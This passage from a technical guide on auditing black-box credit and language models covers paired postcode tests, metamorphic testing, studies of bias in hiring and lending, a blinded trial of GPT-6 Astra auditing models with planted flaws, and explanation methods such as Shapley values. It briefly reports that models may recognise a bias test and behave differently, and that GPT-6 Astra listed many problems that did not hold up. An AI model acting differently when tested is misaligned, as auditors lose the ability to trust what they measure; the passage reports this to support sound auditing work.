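which gives g ≈ 0.79. The uncorrected score is seven points too high. The correction works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on the rest of the letters. It should be checked again if the bank changes its language model, because a grader may be more lenient towards some styles of writing than others.

### How UK audit firms are to test their own AI tools

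Audit firms have the same problem with the language models they buy for their own work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, addressed it in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026). The guidance covers tools that auditors use, for example to summarise a company's board minutes, and not models that they audit. Its approach to testing is still useful because the firms, like the auditor in the lender example, usually cannot examine a model's training data and may not know how some components work.

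Firms often certify a tool before they let staff use it. The FRC assumes that they certify a tool for a particular use, since a model that summarises minutes well may be poor at reading leases. Certification often includes a review of the tool's inputs and design, as well as tests of its outputs. Missing information about the inputs or design does not rule a tool out, but it may affect how much testing the firm needs. The guidance suggests testing four kinds of case, which could also be used for the bank's refusal letters:

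| Kind of case | An instance in the lender example |
|---|---|
| Expected, everyday use | An applicant with too much debt |
| Edge cases | An applicant with no credit history at all |
| Diverse cases, because it is hard to predict where the tool will do badly | Applicants of many ages, occupations and types of income |
| Known weaknesses | A file with no clear reason for refusal, to see whether the model confidently invents one |

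Much of this testing involves judging text, so the FRC suggests structured criteria to reduce bias and inconsistency. A reviewer might check whether each letter gives the actual reason for refusal, gets the figures right and tells the applicant how to complain. This is more useful than a mark out of ten. Assurance from an outside party can help, but the firm may still run its own tests for its particular use.

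The guidance sets no maximum error rate. It leaves the tolerance to professional judgement, which should take into account the number and severity of deficiencies, how the firm will use the outputs and how closely people will review them. This is reasonable for a tool whose work an experienced auditor will check line by line. But the guidance does not require firms to set the tolerance before they see the results, as the draft of ISA 520 would for a financial comparison, so a firm could persuade itself to accept a disappointing score.

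Firms may recertify a tool after an update that materially changes its performance, when they want to use it for something different, when problems appear, or after a certain time. Some firms release a tool to a few teams before certification is complete. Those teams often also carry out the ordinary audit procedures in full, so the firm can directly compare the tool's work with its auditors' own.

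## Changing the inputs and watching the outputs

Two credit models can be equally accurate for different reasons. One might refuse an applicant because of her debts and the other because of her postcode. If people in that postcode tend to have large debts, both models may be right about the same number of loans, and comparing their benchmark scores will not reveal the difference. An auditor can find it by resubmitting the application with only the postcode changed. If the output changes, it depends on the postcode, at least for that applicant.

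Changing the inputs tests a model's logic more directly than comparing groups of real applicants. People in two districts differ in income, debts and much else, so a gap in their approval rates could have many causes, while an application and its altered copy differ only in what the auditor changed. The test also needs no repayment records, so it covers the refused applicants that the benchmark comparison had to leave out. It does not show whether the model should depend on the input that was changed. A credit model should depend on income, for instance.

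### Testing the postcode claim

The vendor claims that postcode has no material effect on decisions. Before running a paired test, the auditor decides that an effect is material if changing the postcode reverses more than 1% of decisions. The auditor then draws 400 logged applications at random from a city's richer districts, gives each a postcode from a poorer district in the same city, and sends both versions to the approved model. Choosing the new postcodes at random could hide a consistent pattern, because some applicants would be helped and others harmed.

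| | Approved with new postcode | Refused with new postcode |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with original postcode** | 240 | 30 |
| **Refused with original postcode** | 6 | 124 |

Changing the postcode reverses 36 of the 400 decisions, a flip rate of 9%. The 95% interval runs from about 6.6% to 12.2%, and even the lower end is far above the threshold, so the vendor's postcode claim is false as stated.

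The flip rate says nothing about direction, for which the auditor can use a sign test. If a poorer postcode were as likely to help an applicant as to harm one, each of the 36 changed decisions would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 is

2 × [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + … + C(36,6)] / 2<sup>36</sup> ≈ 0.00007

where C(36,k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 36. That is about one chance in 14,000. The 364 unchanged decisions play no part, as in McNemar's test, of which this is the exact version. Overall, approvals fall from 270 to 246, or six percentage points, with a margin of error of about three.

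The auditor should report both the flip rate and the direction of the changes. If 18 decisions had changed each way, the approval rate would have stayed the same, but 36 people would still have received a different answer because of their postcode. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15%, but the two groups' success rates differed by only three percentage points.

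The flip rate also depends on how many applicants are near the cutoff. A postcode that adds one percentage point to everybody's default probability reverses a decision only for applicants between 11% and 12%. An auditor who can see the scores should therefore compare those too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether short biographies described professors or nurses, then swapped each person's gender. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.) But the flip rate for the gender swap was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a harmless rewording, because the model usually gave one answer a very high probability.

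### Ruling out other causes

The auditor also resubmits the 400 original applications unchanged. If every decision stays the same, the auditor can be 95% confident that random variation reverses fewer than about 0.75% of decisions, which is too few to explain a flip rate of 9%.

A second control is to replace each postcode with one from an equally rich district. If this also reversed about 36 decisions, the model might be reacting to a mismatch between the postcode and the rest of the address. If it reversed only four, two in each direction, the wealth of the district would be the more likely cause. Either result would count against the vendor's claim, but each would require a different fix.

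Language models need a stricter control because almost any edit can change their answers. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence. Without the second figure, the first would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

Larger rewordings reverse more answers, so the team compares each edit with a rewording that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this method to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for colourful language and none for gender. Comparing the edits only with reruns of the unchanged questions would not have been enough. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had more effect than random variation between runs, but in 12 of those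 14 it had no detectably greater effect than a rewording.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this control can be too strict. If a rewording accidentally changes the meaning, it raises the threshold that the real edit's effect must exceed. A null result therefore means the auditor could not distinguish the effect of gender from the effect of rewording, and a small gender effect may still exist.

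### Varying one input over a range

A sensitivity analysis tests a whole range of values for an input, rather than the two compared in a paired test. The auditor might submit 17 copies of one loan application, changing only the income, from $20,000 to $100,000 in steps of $5,000. The predicted default probability may fall steadily, stay flat or drop suddenly. A sudden drop at $50,000 would mean that two applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars get very different predictions, and the auditor would want to know why.

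This kind of test can catch mistakes that a replay repeats. Suppose again that the vendor's developers mistook monthly income for annual income. As the auditor raises the monthly figure past $10,000 and then $20,000, the predicted risk would probably keep falling steeply, long after a credit officer would expect it to level off.

The curve may differ from one applicant to another. Repeating the analysis for 400 applicants takes 6,800 queries for income alone, and averaging the curves can hide applicants for whom the effect is reversed. The auditor should also test only values that occur in the log, because the model's output for an income of $10 million is of little use if nobody with that income applies to the bank.

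### Relations that must hold when nobody knows the right answer

Even though nobody can say whether an applicant's true probability of default is 9% or 11%, an auditor can say that the model's estimate should not rise when her income rises and nothing else changes. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. According to the paper, the main economic advantage is that somebody has to define the relation only once, and a program can then apply it to any number of cases without needing the correct answer for any of them.

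The income rule is an example of monotonicity, which *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) defines formally. If f is the predicted default probability, a is the applicant's income and b stands for all the other inputs, the rule is

f(a′, b) ≤ f(a, b) whenever a′ ≥ a

One counterexample is enough to show that a model is not monotonic. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a program that searches for counterexamples using queries alone, and its developers tried it on 90 models. The paper also explains that lenders care about monotonicity because they can justify a larger loan by pointing to the applicant's higher income only if the model does increase loans with income.

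| Change | What should happen | What a violation might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the income | Predicted default does not rise | The model learned a pattern from a handful of high earners |
| Increase the existing debts | Predicted default does not fall | Somebody coded a variable backwards |
| List the same debts in another order | The score stays the same | The software reads only the first few entries |
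| Reword an explanation of missed payments without changing the facts | The language model's label stays the same | The label depends on style |

Some language models fail simple tests of this kind. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested twelve models on multiple-choice questions and then swapped the first two options. The swap changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model. An auditor who presented the options in only one order could mistake a model's tendency to pick the first option for a preference about people.

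A model can satisfy every metamorphic relation and still be wrong. For example, a credit model that gave everybody a 7% chance of default would pass all the tests in the table that apply to it. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool for another kind of AI system, calls metamorphic relations necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared such tests with checking labelled answers. In about 27% of cases the original answer was wrong but the relation held, so the metamorphic test missed the error. In about 11% the original answer was right but the relation failed, which suggests a fault that the labelled answer would not have revealed. Some failures were false alarms because the relation made no sense for that input. In lending, for example, a rule that more income must never turn an approval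 into a refusal would be wrong for a subsidised loan with an income ceiling.

### What the postcode swap misses

Swapping the postcode cannot detect a model that relies on a stand-in for it, such as home values. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a similar problem in hiring. When they added membership of a college's alumni network to CVs without names, several language models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from comparable colleges with mostly White students.

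An auditor can look for stand-ins by changing the home value and postcode together, but home value may be a legitimate sign of ability to repay, so an effect would need further explanation. Showing that home values reveal the postcode does not prove that the model uses them as a stand-in for it either. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of CVs with identifying details removed, similarly notes that being able to recover a candidate's background from a CV does not establish that the background affects hiring decisions.

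Changing only the postcode may create an unrealistic application, such as one for a $900,000 home in a district where no home costs more than $300,000. The model's training data may have included nothing similar, so its output may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Hidden in the Reasons*, which tested language models on US mortgage applications. They took real applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and replaced each neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with similar income in the same metropolitan area.

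However, about 53% of the eligible applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in Texas had no suitable match, and the results may not hold for them. Matching neighbourhoods with similar incomes also meant that the study measured the effect of their racial makeup but not the effect of their wealth, which the swap in the lender example was designed to measure.

Inputs can interact. Postcode, for example, might matter only for self-employed applicants under 25, and a random sample of 400 may include only five of them. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs and 1,140 groups of three, so the auditor cannot test every combination thoroughly. The auditor can check whether the 36 reversed decisions have something in common, but has to confirm any pattern on a new sample, because some pattern will nearly always appear by chance.

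### A blinded test with planted flaws

A language model can do some of this searching. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well one could find flaws they had planted. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four types of model on 25 facts about each patient, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models, one for each kind of flaw.

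| Kind of flaw | What the researchers did | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup with too low a risk | Subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds for patients with two or three characteristics, such as women who had lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Made a known danger sign, such as drowsiness, lower the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Added or subtracted 1.0 above an arbitrary point, such as age 69 | 24 of 24 |

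These are large flaws. Subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could run calculations and query the model it was auditing, but could not see that model's internals or any patient records. The 24 flawed models and eight clean ones had random labels. GPT-6 Astra was told to look for problems, but not that anyone had planted them. It audited each model three times, typically taking 16 minutes.

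Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the audit reports before they trained any models, and a program applied those rules. To count as finding a planted subgroup, for example, a report had to describe a group that overlapped enough with the real one and estimate a drop of at least 0.5. Before the first run, the researchers amended seven points of the plan, one of them because the query tool's error messages had exposed the code that added the flaws. After the runs, they checked every call to the tool and found no attempt to look inside it during the query-only runs. They recorded the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to rely on the researchers' account of the timing.

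GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the study counts statistically as only 24 tests, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. All three failures were on the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of any in the study. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list.

The lists were long, though. Across all the query-only runs, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, of which the program could check 1,089. Of these, 655 (60%) failed the check, while the researchers had expected no more than 10%. They later sorted the failures:

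- 412 described something that was present in the model but too small to pass, nearly all of them small steps in models built from decision trees.
- 79 described behaviour that occurred for at least 5% of patients but not on average.
- 164, or 15% of all the checkable reports, described something the researchers could not find in the model.

The false-alarm rate is therefore 60% by the original rule and 15% if only the last group counts. The lower figure is generous, because Liu and Yang devised the categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for the first one. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on unflawed models, but the first problem listed passed the check in only six runs.

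For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional program that found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. But they wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors and had it use the same measures as the check. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem, but it had no list of risk factors. The study therefore does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw it had not been told to look for.

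GPT-6 Astra also wrote formulas to imitate the models. Its formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for formulas fitted by a standard method, but typically had 128 terms instead of 42. For two clean neural networks, the researchers also gave it the weights, which hardly improved the result (95.1% with them, 94.7% without). Their earlier study on simulated data, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), also found that language models with a calculation tool did as well without seeing the weights.

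An accurate description of a model may not be true of the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in the clean models, and only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Similarly, a credit auditor who discovers that a model penalises an unusual combination of inputs would still need repayment records to learn whether such borrowers default more often.

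Liu and Yang recommend using a language model to propose problems and a program to check each one. This would suit the lender example, because the auditor can check every proposal with further queries. But the auditor would have to decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter. Otherwise, much of the audit would be spent on steps too small to affect anyone's loan.

### Language models in hiring and lending

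Researchers have long sent employers matched fictitious applications with different names, and many now test language models in the same way. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied the experiment's design to language models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Every model they tested that was released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, so the results of auditing one version may not hold for the next.

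Results can also change when the test becomes more realistic. Karvonen and Marks first gave language models CVs with simple instructions that included a warning against bias, and found gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. One open model, Mistral Small, had favoured Black candidates by two percentage points and now favoured them by 11. When the prompt described Meta's culture, three commercial models showed gaps of six to nine points.

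The effects were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. A model that shows no gap in a simplified test may therefore still show one in daily use.

Later studies support some of these findings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when the CVs, companies and instructions were all Japanese, and that the name was the main source of the effect. But when Keita and colleagues asked five models to set salaries for 2,484 CVs, in versions that differed in name, pronouns and descriptive wording, the models gave the male versions salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. Part of this gap came from the descriptive wording, which used words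 like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of name, title and pronouns, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

The form of the question may also matter. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests differed only in the names, most models gave everyone the same amount, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. The gap was $121 when the requests also described different situations, which made the test less obvious. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise a bias test and behave accordingly, but also notes that equal shares are the right answer when the needs are identical.

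Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for similar effects in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. To check that their method could detect a bias, they added artificial ones. The method measured a large bias of 0.50 places in a ranking as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect the smallest bias. Hiring was the only area where they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size Lukk had reported, so a small one in lending remains possible.

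Their models gave equal rankings when applications differed only in the name, but also when they differed only in a hobby, so such ties are weak evidence that a model is hiding a bias. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic difference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models, accounts for order effects by running each comparison twice, with the candidates' positions swapped the second time.

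The mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues is the closest to the postcode test. They gave four small language models 8,373 pairs of applications with identical finances but different neighbourhoods. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with details of mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, and 34.0% of the same applications with details of mostly White ones.

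The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions of a New York application, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases for mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% for mostly White ones. An applicant can do little with that reason, and an auditor who compared only approvals and refusals would have missed the difference.

These gaps may be larger than a bank would see in practice. The applications stated the neighbourhood's minority share but left out credit scores, savings and work history, so the models had little other information to use. The vendor's model in the lender example receives much fuller applications, and its 9% flip rate was measured on the kind of applications the bank handles.

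## Calculating an explanation from outside the model

The paired test showed that postcode affects the vendor's decisions, but not how much it contributed to a particular applicant's refusal or whether income matters more. An auditor can investigate these questions with query access alone, by sending the model many altered applications and condensing the outputs into a curve, a few numbers or a simpler model. Data scientists call the result an explanation, although it only summarises how the outputs changed with the inputs.

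The techniques answer different questions, so the auditor should settle on the question before choosing one.

| Technique | Audit question | Data it needs | Choices the auditor makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction change with one input? | A sample of applications | Which applications and which values to try |
| Individual curves | Does the effect differ between applicants? | The same sample | The same |
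| Accumulated local effects | How does an input affect applicants who realistically have values near this one? | A sample large enough to fill every interval | The intervals |
| LIME | Which inputs matter most for applicants close to this one? | One application and artificial variants of it | How close counts as close |
| Shapley values | How do the inputs share the gap between this prediction and the average? | One application and a comparison group | The comparison group, and how to fill in missing inputs |
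| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | One application and the realistic range of each input | How to measure a change, and which inputs may change |
| Surrogate model | What simple rules reproduce most of the outputs? | Many applications with the model's outputs | The type of model, and how much error to accept |

### Curves for one input

In the sensitivity analysis, the auditor varied the income on one application. A plot of the resulting predictions against income is an individual conditional expectation curve, or individual curve. If the auditor does this for many applicants and averages their predictions at each income, the result is a partial dependence curve. Let f be the predicted default probability, a the income the auditor tries and b<sub>i</sub> all the other inputs of applicant i. The height of the curve at a is then

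PD(a) = [f(a, b<sub>1</sub>) + f(a, b<sub>2</sub>) + … + f(a, b<sub>n</sub>)] / n

Three applicants are enough to show what the average can hide:

| | Income set to $40,000 | Income set to $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 12% | 10% |
| Applicant B | 18% | 8% |
| Applicant C | 9% | 12% |
| Average (partial dependence) | 13% | 10% |

The ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests partial dependence as a way to show that a model is monotonic. Here the average risk falls as income rises, as it should, but applicant C's risk goes up. A falling average therefore does not prove that the model is monotonic for every applicant. The same queries also produce each applicant's individual curve, and a program can list every curve that rises.

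Both kinds of curve can mislead when inputs are correlated, because the auditor gives applicants values that nobody like them has. In 2021 France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, asked teams to explain banks' credit models using queries alone. Dupont (2022), in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, reports that some teams looked at applicants a bank would find implausible, such as a 50-year-old student, and that these cases sometimes had significant effects. Hansen and Loftus, in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, call these curves useful for displaying relationships, but warn that the methods available to an auditor without access to the model's internals have severe limitations.

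### Accumulated local effects

This technique copes better with correlated inputs because it moves each applicant only a short distance. To study home value, the auditor would:

1. Divide the home values in the log into, say, 20 intervals with equal numbers of applicants.
2. Submit two copies of each application, one with the home value at the bottom of the applicant's own interval and one with it at the top.
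3. Subtract the lower copy's prediction from the upper copy's, and average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval onwards, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

If interval k runs from z<sub>k−1</sub> to z<sub>k</sub> and contains n<sub>k</sub> applicants, its average difference is

D<sub>k</sub> = (1/n<sub>k</sub>) × Σ [f(z<sub>k</sub>, b<sub>i</sub>) − f(z<sub>k−1</sub>, b<sub>i</sub>)]

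and the curve's height at z<sub>k</sub> is D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub> + … + D<sub>k</sub>, minus the constant that centres it.

Suppose the vendor's model has a quirk that adds ten percentage points of risk for anyone who earns under $30,000 and owns a home worth over $500,000. No such person has ever applied, and everyone in the log with a home worth over $400,000 earns at least $30,000. But partial dependence raises every applicant's home value past $500,000, including the 30% of applicants who earn under $30,000, so its curve jumps by three points there. The accumulated curve doesn't jump, because the auditor moves only applicants who already own expensive homes past $500,000, and they all earn at least $30,000.

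Which curve is more useful depends on the purpose of the test. The accumulated curve better describes how the bank treated its past applicants, because the quirk never affected them. The other curve shows the jump, which makes it more useful to an auditor looking for coding mistakes.

The accumulated curve also takes fewer queries. With 400 applicants it takes 800, compared with 6,800 for partial dependence at 17 values. However, the auditor has to choose the intervals. According to the ICO, very narrow intervals make the estimates unstable, and very wide ones hide the shape of the relationship. Postcodes have no natural order, so the auditor would first have to rank them by something like average house price.

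### A straight line near one applicant

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the model with a simple formula that holds only near one applicant. The auditor generates perhaps 1,000 random variants of her application, gets a prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. Variants closer to the real application count for more. If z<sub>i</sub> is a variant, w<sub>i</sub> its weight and g the simple formula, the auditor chooses g to make this total as small as possible:

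Σ w<sub>i</sub> × [f(z<sub>i</sub>) − g(z<sub>i</sub>)]²

The multipliers in g are the explanation. One of them might show that, for applicants similar to this one, an extra $1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by 0.3 percentage points.

The difficulty lies in deciding what "near" means. Suppose that, other things being equal, the model predicts an 18% chance of default for anyone earning under $50,000 and 10% for everyone else. An applicant earns $45,000. The auditor tries incomes spread evenly around hers, gives them equal weight and fits a straight line:

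| Incomes tried | Effect of an extra $1,000 in the fitted line |
|---|---|
| $41,000 to $49,000 | None |
| $35,000 to $55,000 | 0.45 points less risk |
| $5,000 to $85,000 | 0.15 points less risk |

All three lines are correct fits to the same model, but none shows the most useful fact, that another $5,000 a year would have brought the applicant below the bank's 12% cutoff. Her individual curve would show this at once. According to the ICO, there is no settled way to define the neighbourhood, and small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations. LIME's developers later proposed anchors, which are rules with stated limits on where they apply. For this applicant, an anchor might be that the model refuses nearly everyone with an income under $50,000 and two recent missed payments.

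### Dividing one prediction among the inputs

Suppose a model predicts a 26% probability that an applicant will default, while its average prediction for all applicants is 10%. Shapley values divide the 16-point gap among the inputs. They are a type of feature attribution, which is a set of numbers that assigns each input a share of the credit for one output. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP is the best-known set of methods for applying them to models.

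Suppose the model has only three inputs: income, repayment history and postcode. The auditor needs the model's prediction when only some of these are known. Since the model may not accept missing inputs, the auditor fills each unknown input with other applicants' values, one after another, and averages the predictions.

| Inputs known | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Income | 14% |
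| Repayment history | 18% |
| Postcode | 12% |
| Income and history | 20% |
| Income and postcode | 18% |
| History and postcode | 20% |
| All three | 26% |

The auditor then adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and records how many percentage points each one adds.

| Order | Income | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, history, postcode | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Income, postcode, history | 4 | 8 | 4 |
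| History, income, postcode | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| History, postcode, income | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Postcode, income, history | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Postcode, history, income | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **4.67** | **7.67** | **3.67** |

The three values sum to 16, the whole gap. A general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. If v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in set S are known and n is the number of inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

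φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For postcode, the sum is

(1/3 × 2) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/3 × 6) = 3.67

Postcode adds two points if it enters the calculation first and six if it enters last, so there are several correct measures of how much it mattered. Six points is its effect given this applicant's actual income and history. A paired test on her application would give the same figure if the auditor repeated it with every postcode in the comparison group and averaged the results. Two points is its effect when nothing else about her is known, and 3.67 is the average over all the orders. A vendor would probably prefer to quote two points and the applicant's lawyer six, so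 an audit report should state which measure it uses.

With her income and history known and the postcode averaged out, her predicted risk is still 20%, well above the cutoff, so none of these figures means that postcode caused the refusal.

The comparison group also affects the answer. If the auditor compares this applicant with approved borrowers, whose average was 7%, the values have to add up to 19 instead of 16. That comparison is suited to explaining why the model rated her differently from the people who got loans.

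The auditor also has to decide how to fill in the missing inputs. Drawing each one independently can create unrealistic applicants, as partial dependence does. Drawing them from people who resemble the applicant in the known inputs avoids this, but it can attribute an effect to a field the model never read. Home values differ between postcodes, for example, so learning the postcode would change the expected home value and hence the average prediction. Because the vendor's postcode claim is about the field itself, the auditor should test it by drawing the missing values independently and accept some unrealistic applicants.

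The number of queries grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three inputs and 200 people in the comparison group, one explanation takes 1,401 queries. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations, and one explanation would take over 200 million queries. In practice, auditors estimate the values from a random selection of orders of the inputs. A thousand orders take about 20,000 queries if each uses one person from the comparison group. Dupont describes another shortcut, called Active Coalitions of Variables, which calculates Shapley values only for the most influential inputs.

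### Ranking inputs across the whole log

An auditor who wants to know which inputs matter most overall can average each input's Shapley values across many applicants, ignoring their signs. Permutation importance takes less computation. The auditor shuffles one input among the applicants, for example by giving each one somebody else's income, and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. To measure accuracy, the auditor needs cases with known outcomes.

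In the lender example, the vendor's model had an AUC of 0.66 on the 2,000 loans with known outcomes. If shuffling incomes lowered this to 0.60 and shuffling postcodes left it at 0.66, postcode would add nothing measurable to the accuracy of the ranking, but the model might still use it. In the paired test, changing the postcode reversed 36 of 400 decisions. Together, the two results would suggest that the model penalises applicants for their postcode without gaining accuracy, which is worse for the bank than either result alone.

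Auditors can use two other measures for more specific questions. Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a model's predictions each input accounts for, and the Alan Turing Institute lists them among the techniques that work on any black box. The H-statistic measures how strongly inputs interact, so an auditor might use it to check whether postcode matters more for the self-employed. It takes a lot of computing, though, and the ICO says there is no established threshold for how large an interaction must be to count.

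### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an application that would have altered the decision. In a paired test, the auditor picks the change and observes the result. Here the auditor picks the result and searches for the change. If x is a refused application and x′ an altered copy, the auditor looks for the x′ that minimises

Σ |x′<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| / s<sub>j</sub>, subject to f(x′) < 12%

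where j runs over the inputs and s<sub>j</sub> puts them on a common scale. The search can work from decisions alone, although it goes faster if the auditor can see the scores.

Which change counts as the smallest can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a refused applicant earns $45,000 and owes $40,000, and the model would approve her if she either earned $9,000 more or owed $6,000 less. If incomes in the log typically vary by $15,000 and debts by $8,000, dividing each change by the typical variation gives 0.60 for income and 0.75 for debt, so the income change is smaller. As percentages of her own figures, the changes are 20% for income and 15% for debt, which makes the debt change smaller. The ICO accepts that the choice between possible explanations can seem arbitrary, and recommends using counterfactuals alongside other techniques.

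An auditor can restrict the search to inputs that should not matter. For example, the auditor could change only the postcode, trying every postcode in the city for each refused applicant. This would find all the refusals in the sample that a different postcode would have reversed. It takes more queries than the paired test, which tried one new postcode per applicant, but it also finds refusals that only other postcodes would have reversed.

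Banks have a reason to restrict the search in the opposite way, because advice is useful to customers only if they can act on it. Dupont reports that some teams in the French exercise wanted explanations to include inputs that customers can change. Customers can sometimes change the loan amount, but not their household income. Other teams pointed out that a bank should tell a customer if age contributed to a refusal, even though nobody can change their age. An auditor who reviews only the advice a bank sends to customers could therefore miss the inputs most likely to cause concern.

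An auditor can also test which inputs were enough to settle a decision. The auditor keeps some inputs fixed, replaces the rest with values from other applicants and counts how often the decision stays the same. If fixing only income and repayment history preserves a refusal 98% of the time, the other inputs could rarely have changed the outcome. Active Coalitions of Variables uses this test to find the smallest group of inputs that is enough to settle a decision.

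### Imitating the whole model

A surrogate model is a model that the auditor trains to reproduce the audited model's outputs. It is usually simple, often a small decision tree or a list of rules. The formulas GPT-6 Astra wrote in the blinded test were also surrogates, though they were not simple.

The auditor measures fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate reproduces the original, on applications that played no part in the training. The ICO suggests R². If f(x) is the vendor's score for an application, g(x) the surrogate's and f̄ the vendor's average score,

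R² = 1 − Σ [f(x) − g(x)]² / Σ [f(x) − f̄]²

A surrogate that copies the model perfectly has an R² of 1, and one that always gives the model's average score has an R² of 0. A credit auditor should also count how often the two models make the same decision, because a small error in a score near the cutoff can change the decision.

Suppose a decision tree with ten rules has an R² of 0.92 and makes the same decision as the vendor's model for 96% of applicants. None of its rules uses postcode, but this doesn't support the postcode claim. The tree and the model differ on the other 4% of the log, which is 1,600 decisions, and postcode could account for many of them. The auditor's threshold for a material effect was only 1%. The tree is more useful for finding things to test. If it has a rule for refusing applicants with exactly two credit cards, for instance, the auditor can check with a few queries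 whether the vendor's model does the same.

### Comparing the surrogate with real outcomes

A surrogate shows roughly what a model does, but the auditor also needs to know whether the evidence justifies it. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, proposed training one readable model on the audited model's scores and another on what really happened. Differences between the two then show where the scores depart from the outcomes. The method predates most current work on auditing AI, and it suits auditors with poor access because it needs only a log of scores and outcomes, with no queries at all. In the lender example it would run as follows:

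1. The auditor takes the 2,000 loans with known outcomes, along with the vendor's score for each.
2. If the log-odds of default do not rise in a straight line with the score, the auditor rescales the scores until they do. Otherwise the two models would differ merely because the vendor stretched part of its scale.
3. The auditor trains a surrogate to predict the scores.
4. The auditor trains an outcome model of the same type, on the same loans and inputs, to predict who defaulted.
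5. The auditor subtracts one model from the other, input by input. Retraining both on different random parts of the data gives a margin of error for each difference.

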